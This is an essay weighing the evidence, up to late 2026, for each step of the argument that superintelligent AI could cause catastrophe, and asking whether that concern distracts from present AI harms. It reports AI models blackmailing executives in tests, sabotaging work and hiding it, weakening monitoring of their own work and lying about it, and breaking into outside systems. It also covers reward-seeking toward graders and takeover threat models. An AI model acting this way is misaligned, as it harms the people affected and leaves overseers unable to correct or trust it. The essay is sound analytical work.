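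Ordinary work inside AI companies is also harder for models than METR's tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from the companies' own data that their agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times his OpenAI figure. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained.

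But the same agents are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

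In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that no person had managed to prove. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

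Critics can no longer rule out machines beating the best experts at hard intellectual work, but they can still doubt that machines will do so broadly. It is easy to train a model on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which is not true of running a research group or a ministry.

### Arriving soon

The most alarming forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development. In 2021 this was still a theory, dating back to I. J. Good. Companies have since begun to measure the effect and have reached different conclusions.

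Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn. They found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by its index of benchmark scores, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a wider range for the true figure, from 1.3 to 3, and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

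Outsiders can't check the main finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Both claims can be true, because a company also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

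Other laboratories report less acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. *Decrypt* reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November, however, *The News International* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing much of the work while progress continues at the old rate. The situation may also have changed between the two reports, or Kavukcuoglu may have described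 his company's products more favourably than its analysts do.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecast dates earlier on 10 November. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the dates are no more reliable than that estimate.

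Even the accuracy of the "AI 2027" scenario depends on how it is measured. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at how fast benchmark scores are rising and judges that the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam looks at what agents get done in a working day and calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points to one reason for the difference: the measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics.

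However, the second link requires only that superintelligence come soon enough to matter now, not that it come in 2027. If laws and treaties take a decade to put in place, an arrival in 2040 would be soon enough. Someone who distrusts all the latest forecasts could still accept that superintelligence will come by then.

### Pursuing unintended goals

The evidence in 2021 was largely of specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for but not what they wanted. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an OpenAI agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. It went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race, because circling scored more. In another case, which harmed patients, a system that American hospitals used to decide who needed extra care predicted each patient's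 medical costs. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than they were.

Hadshar considered the evidence for this kind of failure strong. But she knew of no public example of an AI seeking power to pursue goals its makers hadn't intended, and the researchers she interviewed relied more on conceptual arguments than on experiments.

Since then, researchers have tested models in invented companies. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a study that gave 16 models access to company email. The models discovered that someone planned to replace them, or that their instructions conflicted with the company's plans. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. A follow-up in 2026 found that Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a research project without permission in 19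 of 20 runs, and hid it in 11. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures and left the models few alternatives, so the results don't measure how often models do this in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can behave this way without anybody asking it to.

It is harder to determine what such a model is aiming at. During training, a program or another model grades each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high grade. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims to do what the developers want and one that aims only for a high grade behave alike. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training.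 They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it did. The later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the third link, because nobody at OpenAI set out to make a model that prefers the grader's wishes to its developers'. But it comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result. It also doesn't show what a model that has learned to please graders does once it is in use and nobody is grading it. The model might keep doing good work out of habit, or it might try to get control of whatever determines its score. The second possibility is the one that worries people, but nobody has shown that it would happen.

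*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that making training more varied, while keeping the amount of computation the same, favours strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, spread evenly across the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one of them gets 100 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it gets one. A model that works out what the grader wants has 1,000 chances in both cases. Developers have good reason to vary the training, since they want models that can do many different things. The prediction still needs testing on large models.

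An article in Breakthrough Journal calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by breaking into a website. This is a fair criticism of loose usage. But if misalignment means pursuing goals that the makers or users did not intend, the second case clearly counts, and the first is mainly misuse. The article also argues that humanity has no single will for a machine to share. That makes it hard to say what an ideal AI would do, but people who disagree about politics can agree that an agent shouldn't blackmail its employer.

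### Stopping and correcting it

In 2021 there were hardly any AI agents. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*. Anthropic had also disclosed several cases, including some in which its models entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

Many people blame these incidents on poor set-up. All four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) come from security tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and it was connected. *Breakthrough Journal* adds that in OpenAI's best-known case the agents had impossible tasks, an almost unlimited computing budget and a badly secured test environment. It compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something fails, and finds no clear evidence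 of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards.

This reading explains some incidents better than others. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, as it then did for all its security tests, so the model's access was not a misconfiguration. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. *ABC News* reported two further cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October. OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Among other criticisms, thezvi's *Anthropic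 Versus Anthropic* lists a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later walked the letter back.

If the critics are right that poor set-up was the cause, the third link looks a little less likely, but the fourth link, that people fail to stop or correct the system, looks a little more likely. People fail in this way when they accidentally connect a test to the internet, or when they switch off the safeguards and underestimate what the model will do.

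How quickly people notice incidents also matters. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. It had missed some records, and in August it discovered a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company caught the incidents and told those affected, though seven months late in one case. That was good enough for a system that could do little damage in seven months.

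In August Anthropic published a risk report whose argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models couldn't yet do enough harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it asked for no redactions.

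That judgement makes the record so far less comforting. If the models are safe because they are limited, each advance that confirms the first link removes some of the reason for thinking them safe. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), raises a similar concern about warning signs. It found the July models' risk low but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

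There is also evidence on the other side. In September *Reuters*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. So a leading company can find a problem before release and hold back a valuable product because of it, as Pinker and LeCun would expect. This is better evidence than Carlsmith had, since he had to argue from nuclear accidents and human cloning.

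It is evidence about stopping under easy conditions, though. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its business was short. The company could also test the model and see it fail. The fourth link concerns a harder case, in which a system may pass the tests because it detects that it is being tested, and the company's rivals are close behind.

Getting companies to stop together is harder. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. METR's researchers were at Anthropic during those weeks, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that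 they found the company moving about twice as fast as a year before. After only a few weeks it is too early to judge whether a slowdown will follow, but so far there is little sign of one despite the support.

### Permanent catastrophe

No AI has come near causing an existential catastrophe, and researchers couldn't study one afterwards. The evidence for the fifth link therefore consists of analysis, as it did in 2021, though some of it is now more careful.

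The RAND study that *Breakthrough Journal* attacks is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025). They started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI conclusively threatens human survival, and tried to refute it. For nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, they asked first what it would take to kill everyone, given that people live almost everywhere and adapt, and then whether an AI could bring that about.

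They found no scenario in which AI would definitely cause human extinction, but they couldn't rule out the danger. They thought there were too few nuclear warheads to kill everyone. A pandemic would probably leave isolated survivors, whom the AI would have to hunt down. Heating the climate with powerful industrial gases could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. In every case, they thought extinction would be extremely hard to cause. An AI would need the aim of causing it, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping without being noticed, and a way to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

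Those four requirements can be compared with what AI does now. Models deceive people in tests, and companies are connecting them to more and more equipment. No model has shown an aim of killing everyone, and none could keep a power station or a chip factory running by itself. That inability supports the argument by Richards and colleagues that a machine would need people for a long time.

*Breakthrough Journal*'s objection about the warheads suggests that the study treated as fixed some things that a very capable AI could change. The study also gives no probability. A scenario may be unlikely even if researchers can't rule it out, and ruling out one or two leaves all those that nobody thought of.

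RAND examined only extinction, which is one part of what the fifth link covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two other permanent outcomes. Civilisation could collapse beyond repair while some people survived, or people could live comfortably but lose all real influence over their future. This loss of influence could happen without a virus or a war, if governments and companies handed over one decision after another to AI until they had no practical way to take them back. Handing over decisions isn't enough by itself to cause this outcome, since people may keep the power to reverse it.

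Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an accident to a permanent outcome needs its own support. A security breach is evidence that an AI can get into a computer system. Anyone who predicts extinction must still explain why the damage would spread, why nobody could stop it, and why no group of survivors anywhere could recover. None of the incidents of 2026 bears on those later steps, because their effects were limited and people repaired the damage.

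### Whether safety work does anything

In 2021 researchers could propose safety methods, but they had few capable systems to try them on. The clearest success since then is on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of the original scenario. Anthropic changed how it trains its models, and in May 2026 it reported that several later models never attempted blackmail in that scenario. This is evidence against the view that nothing useful can be done today, because people's work made a very bad behaviour rare or eliminated it.

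How much a good result proves depends on the test. Anthropic warned that the newer models might have known about the scenario in advance, and that a good result there did not guarantee one elsewhere. Rare behavior can also be missed by chance. A model that attempted blackmail in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so. The follow-up study used new scenarios and still found sabotage and concealment in models from several companies. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic cautions that a safety claim is only as good as the evaluation behind it, and that good evaluations are hard to build.

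Other work has changed the conditions in which models are tested. Anthropic stopped running many of its tests with internet access and added live monitoring to some that still need it. The AI Security Institute no longer connects its security tests to the internet by default. These measures prevent accidents like those in 2026, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The number of working weeks that OpenAI researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, although this measures effort rather than results.

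Højmark and colleagues' experiment also suggests something developers could try before a model is powerful. If they can see at what stage of training a model begins to side with the grader, they can change the training and check whether it stops. Nobody knows whether any of these methods will work on a system that understands its testers better than they understand it.

### Carlsmith's product with two premises granted

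Carlsmith's first two premises have done well. The first requires only systems that outperform the best people at some powerful tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation, and the models of late 2026 meet that description or come close. The second is that people have strong incentives to build them. In October OpenAI's median researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more, so the incentives are hard to dispute. If we set both premises to 1 and keep Carlsmith's other numbers, the product becomes

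1 × 1 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

Removing two of Carlsmith's doubts nearly doubles his total, from about 5% to about 10%. The other four numbers still date from 2021, when he didn't know about reward-seeking, the agent incidents or the shelved model, so the new total isn't a current estimate of the risk. He had already raised his own estimate above 10% by May 2022, long before most of this evidence existed.

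The calculation also gives no reason to change those four numbers, because Carlsmith estimated each one on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. The 40% for the third premise was his probability that safe systems would be hard to build if people could build such systems and wanted to. Learning that they can and do makes the conclusion more likely, but it doesn't change the 40%.

The truth of an early premise can be evidence about a later one if the two are correlated, for instance because they share a cause. Here the relevant evidence is how the first premises came true. Powerful systems arrived decades before 2070, from companies in close competition that don't fully understand how their models work. That leaves less time to prepare and gives each company a reason to hurry, so it should make failure at the later stages more likely. But the systems also arrived with visible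 faults and did little damage when they went wrong. Companies have had a chance to learn from these small accidents, which Carlsmith had counted on as warnings.

Readers can reasonably draw opposite conclusions. A reader impressed by Højmark and colleagues' result might raise the probability of the third premise from 40% to 60%, which takes the total to about 15%. Another, impressed by the disappearance of blackmail, might lower it to 20%, which takes the total back to about 5%. Their totals differ by a factor of three even though they agree on every fact about capabilities. A reader who halved the probabilities of both the third and fifth premises would arrive at 2.5%, half of Carlsmith's original estimate, even after granting the first two premises completely.

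Further evidence would matter most for the premises with the lowest probabilities. Confirming a premise divides the total probability by the probability that premise had before, so confirming one at 80% multiplies the total by 1.25, while confirming one at 40% multiplies it by 2.5. Carlsmith's two 40% premises concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people regain control after a serious failure. An AI proving another famous theorem would be little evidence about either.

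The table returns to the six links of the usual chain, which differ somewhat from Carlsmith's premises.

| Link | Around 2021 | Observed by December 2026 | Still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses humans broadly | Extrapolation from models that could do only short tasks | New proofs of famous conjectures; half of software tasks that take a person about 27 hours | Superiority in research judgement and other open-ended work |
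| 2. It does so soon | Forecasts spread over many decades | Time horizons doubling every 3.6 months; an estimated twofold speed-up at Anthropic, much less at OpenAI | Whether AI keeps speeding up its own development; any particular date |
| 3. It pursues unintended goals | Specification gaming, mostly in games | Growing preference for the grader in one training run; deception and sabotage in simulations | Lasting goals that lead a system to seek power |
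| 4. People fail to stop or correct it | Hardly any agents to correct | Unauthorised actions that people found and ended, one after seven months; one model shelved before release | Control of a system more capable than its overseers |
| 5. The result is a permanent catastrophe | Thought experiments | Limited damage only; a RAND study that could not rule out extinction | Almost the whole link |
| 6. Something useful can be done today | Proposals with few capable systems to try them on | Blackmail eliminated in one known test; tighter test environments | Whether the methods work on much stronger systems |

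## Does concern about superintelligence take attention from present harms?

Critics who call superintelligence speculative often add, as Doctorow and Mitchell do, that talking about it hurts people AI is already harming. A mistaken worry does little damage if it takes nothing from anyone else, so this part of the objection holds only if the two concerns compete for something such as attention.

### What companies might gain

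Timnit Gebru, an outspoken critic of the AI industry, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over her research on large language models. In Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), an interview published on 1 October, she accuses company heads of marketing faulty systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She thinks they want to police themselves instead of answering for damage under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The companies do have access to governments. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on AI's risks, and six days later Musk, Amodei, Huang and other executives signed voluntary safety standards with Donald Trump at the White House.

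AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reproduces two related complaints from the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised. The first is that if governments expect AI to be all-powerful, they will race each other to develop it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that talk of doom lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly objects to a story in which only the people building the machine can protect everyone else from it.

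Exaggeration may also cause harm directly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that it has encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before the technology is ready, and has made newcomers more likely to accept AI's mistakes. A columnist for ITWeb dislikes the phrase "gone rogue" because it hides the role of the people who gave the AI its permissions.

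Mitchell's version of the charge doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, because a legislature has limited time for hearings. Researchers could identify the victims of the hospital system that underrated Black patients' needs. If a committee spends its one day on AI discussing extinction, patients like these wait longer for its attention.

It is less clear that companies profit from frightening people. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings of 2026 led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which it says would be a massive failure as marketing. Anthropic's sale went ahead in November, and the *Associated Press* called it the biggest ever. So the warnings didn't scare investors away, but the sale doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

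*ITWeb* compares AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which worked to weaken or confuse public debate about their products. But those industries usually played down the dangers, as Swoboda and colleagues say. So while the comparison is a good reason to distrust what companies say about their own products, it gives little reason to think that industries escape regulation by warning of extinction. Companies can also want weak rules while fearing their own technology. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for international coordination within weeks of a meeting, attended by Sam Altman, at which the US government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly.

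Even sincere warnings could displace public concern, press coverage, legislation, or research money and staff. The evidence is different for each.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, on how such narratives affect public concern. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. A control group saw no news. Everyone else read five headlines with short opening texts, all on one subject: AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

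The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second rise could easily be chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

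One result suggests some distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.051). When the same question was asked in the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. The drop may therefore have been a fluke, but a small effect remains possible.

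People using a rating scale can report high concern about both bias and extinction, but an editor filling a front page or a foundation dividing a budget has to trade one off against the other. Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news. The experiments do support Hoes's claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, which is only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

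### Press coverage

In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *TechCentral.ie*, a wide range of news outlets reported this claim within days. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for hardly asking whether people who build AI are the right people to predict its effects. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says the press either ignores critical voices or puts them in a "sceptics box".

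Existential risk clearly got a lot of coverage that month. To show that it displaced other stories, someone would also have to count the ones about discrimination or fraud that editors would otherwise have run, which is much harder. Koçak and colleagues analysed interviews from one podcast, which give a rough idea of the proportions there. Guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, compared with 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. That made existential risk one of the most discussed topics, but it still accounted for only about 11% of all the conclusions.

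Swoboda and colleagues cite an older analysis of Google searches from the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause had also made extinction a popular subject. It estimated that when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates are valid only if no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful, and people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

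Much of the 2026 coverage was about events that had already happened. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the message-board plot, which targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the industry use. OpenAI called those actions benign. A break-in is a present harm with a known victim and also the kind of event that makes people fear losing control of stronger systems, so a story about one covers both subjects.

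### Laws

California lawmakers continued to address present harms after existential risk became a popular subject. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues cite this, along with President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, as evidence that concern about existential risk does not draw attention away from present harms. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but anyone can check these examples, though they are at least two years old.

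Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international bodies could handle the other harms better.

In 2026 the critics could also point to US senator Bernie Sanders. He hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" and later proposed banning superintelligence. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) criticised the panel. MDZ's *el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* reports Gebru's complaint that politicians rely on company press releases instead of consulting mathematicians. She says that Sanders's bills follow technical announcements ever more quickly, and that the hurry produces badly written laws. A senator's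 time is limited, so this work probably took some attention from present harms, though we can only guess what Sanders would have done with the time.

Governments can neglect present harms for reasons unrelated to concern about superintelligence. In Hendrix's *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism* (2026), the legal scholar Spencer Overton argues that the Trump administration has eliminated safeguards against algorithmic bias and treats work on bias as an ideological threat to innovation. Fear of superintelligence can hardly be the motive, since the interviewer in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation* says that Trump calls the threat from AI a hoax. Ending discussion of extinction would therefore give this administration no more reason to restore the safeguards.

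### Money and staff

Concern about superintelligence most plausibly takes grants and careers away from work on present harms, because a dollar or a working year can go to only one project. But the early figures don't show a decline. In August 2023, a few months after the first wave of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute. Both grants were larger than its previous ones to the same organisations. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These sums might have been larger without the publicity. Foundations also often take months to decide, so some of the money may reflect earlier priorities.

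Displacement is clearer in career advice. In 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours, which helps people find jobs that do a lot of good, decided to focus its new effort on the transition to human-level AI. People who follow its advice give up other work, but that work could as easily have been on global health or climate change as on biased software. Richards and his co-authors described this wider displacement in *Noema*, arguing that a focus on extinction by AI would draw attention from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

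Work on present harms and work on superintelligence could also both draw on money that now goes to making AI more capable. AI companies spend far more on that than foundations spend on either concern, and a law could require the companies to pay for more testing of every kind.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some critics of superintelligence talk recommend much the same measures as the people they criticise. *ITWeb*'s columnist wants independent testing, incident reporting, and consequences for preventable failures. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* favours independent experts who can monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. AlgorithmWatch concentrates on present and near-term harms, but it also takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making them the sole focus.

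Testing before release can serve both people concerned about present harms and people concerned about superintelligence, even though they need different tests. One inspector might check whether a model gives worse medical advice to women, and another whether it deceives people when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. Both need the company to give them access to the model before release. *TechCentral.ie* reports that Anthropic refused to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing. A right of access for outside researchers would help in such cases, whatever the researchers were looking for.

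A duty to report incidents works similarly. If companies had to report wrongful arrests and computer break-ins to the same office, its staff could notice that both kinds of failure had the same cause, such as releasing a system before anyone had checked its permissions.

Liability, which Gebru wants courts to enforce, gives a company a reason to be careful about any harm it might have to pay for. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

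Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology works on the effects AI has on people today. In *Between The Lines*, she traces both these harms and the risks from superintelligence to haste, and wants developers to have more time for safety testing. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in 2023 that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Price adds that decisions made now can limit the choices people have later. For example, a regulator that had spent five years learning to inspect hiring software would already have lawyers, laboratories and legal powers when a more dangerous system appeared.

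### Measures that set them against each other

Agreement is harder on whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Publishing them lets independent researchers look for bias and lets small firms avoid depending on a few large companies, which helps reduce the concentration of power that Gebru fears. But nobody can recall published weights, and a user can train the safeguards away. People who worry about catastrophe therefore want to keep the most capable models closed. The conflict is mostly about those models, since few people fear small ones such as translation programs.

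A regulator also has to decide what to measure first. Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed covered the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much harm. The hospital system was one of these smaller, specialised models, and a rule that applied only above a certain amount of computing power would have missed it. Swoboda and colleagues find most of the distraction argument unsupported but grant that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

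A pause in training larger models would not change the software already used in hiring, policing and medicine. It might also make the companies that already have the best models more powerful, if nobody else could catch up. But people who object to the electricity and water that new data centres use might welcome a pause.

The two concerns also conflict over secrecy, because a government that fears the theft of a dangerous model will let few people examine it, while researchers looking for discrimination want wide access. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that treating AI mainly as a security matter doesn't help society. She worries that this can take decisions out of public debate.

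### When present harms add up

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said his worries were different from Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who described the accumulative catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks separating the two kinds of worry overlooks how small harms can combine. She compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

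She draws on the study of complex systems such as power grids and financial markets, in which a local failure spreads to whatever depends on it. Some of the effects then feed back and make the original problem worse. For example, a government may respond to unrest with more surveillance, and citizens' resistance may lead to still more, with each round leaving society less able to survive the next shock.

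Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

A small calculation shows how present harms could raise existential risk without directly killing anyone. Say a severe worldwide shock has a 20% chance of occurring in a given decade. If a healthy society has a one-in-1,000 chance of never recovering from it, the risk of permanent collapse that decade is 0.02%. If years of fraud, surveillance and distrust raise that chance to one in 50, the risk becomes 0.4%, twenty times as high. (These figures are invented.)

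The story is a thought experiment, and it also depends on a chain of premises. Several kinds of damage have to grow at once, repairs have to fail, and the collapse has to be permanent, although societies have recovered from wars, plagues and depressions. A critic who rejects the usual case for concern because it has too many steps should be equally wary of this one. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications. Being unfairly refused a loan matters to the person who needed the money, whether or not it weakens civilisation. But if she is right about even some harms, such as attacks on power grids or the collapse of trust in evidence, people working on those harms are also reducing existential risk.

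### Choosing between them

When the two concerns compete, critics have to show both that concern about superintelligence takes resources from work on present harms and that this work deserves them more. Firefighters who leave a burning shed for a burning school aren't distracted, because the school matters more. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the thesis of existential risk mainly an "ideological distraction", but only after arguing that the record of 2023 to 2025 contained no sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or uncontrollable lethal misalignment. If that argument fails, the charge of distraction loses much of its support.

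To compare work on superintelligence with work on present harms, people have to consider how large and how certain the harm is, how much others are already doing about it, how much extra work would help, and how much time is left. Scale favours work on superintelligence, because a present harm rarely threatens everyone. Present harms are more certain because they already have victims, and investigators can often find out what went wrong, which usually makes these harms easier to fix. Neglect varies by country. Where a government has abandoned work on bias, a new researcher may find more left to do on bias than in a crowded field of safety research, but the reverse may be true in another country.

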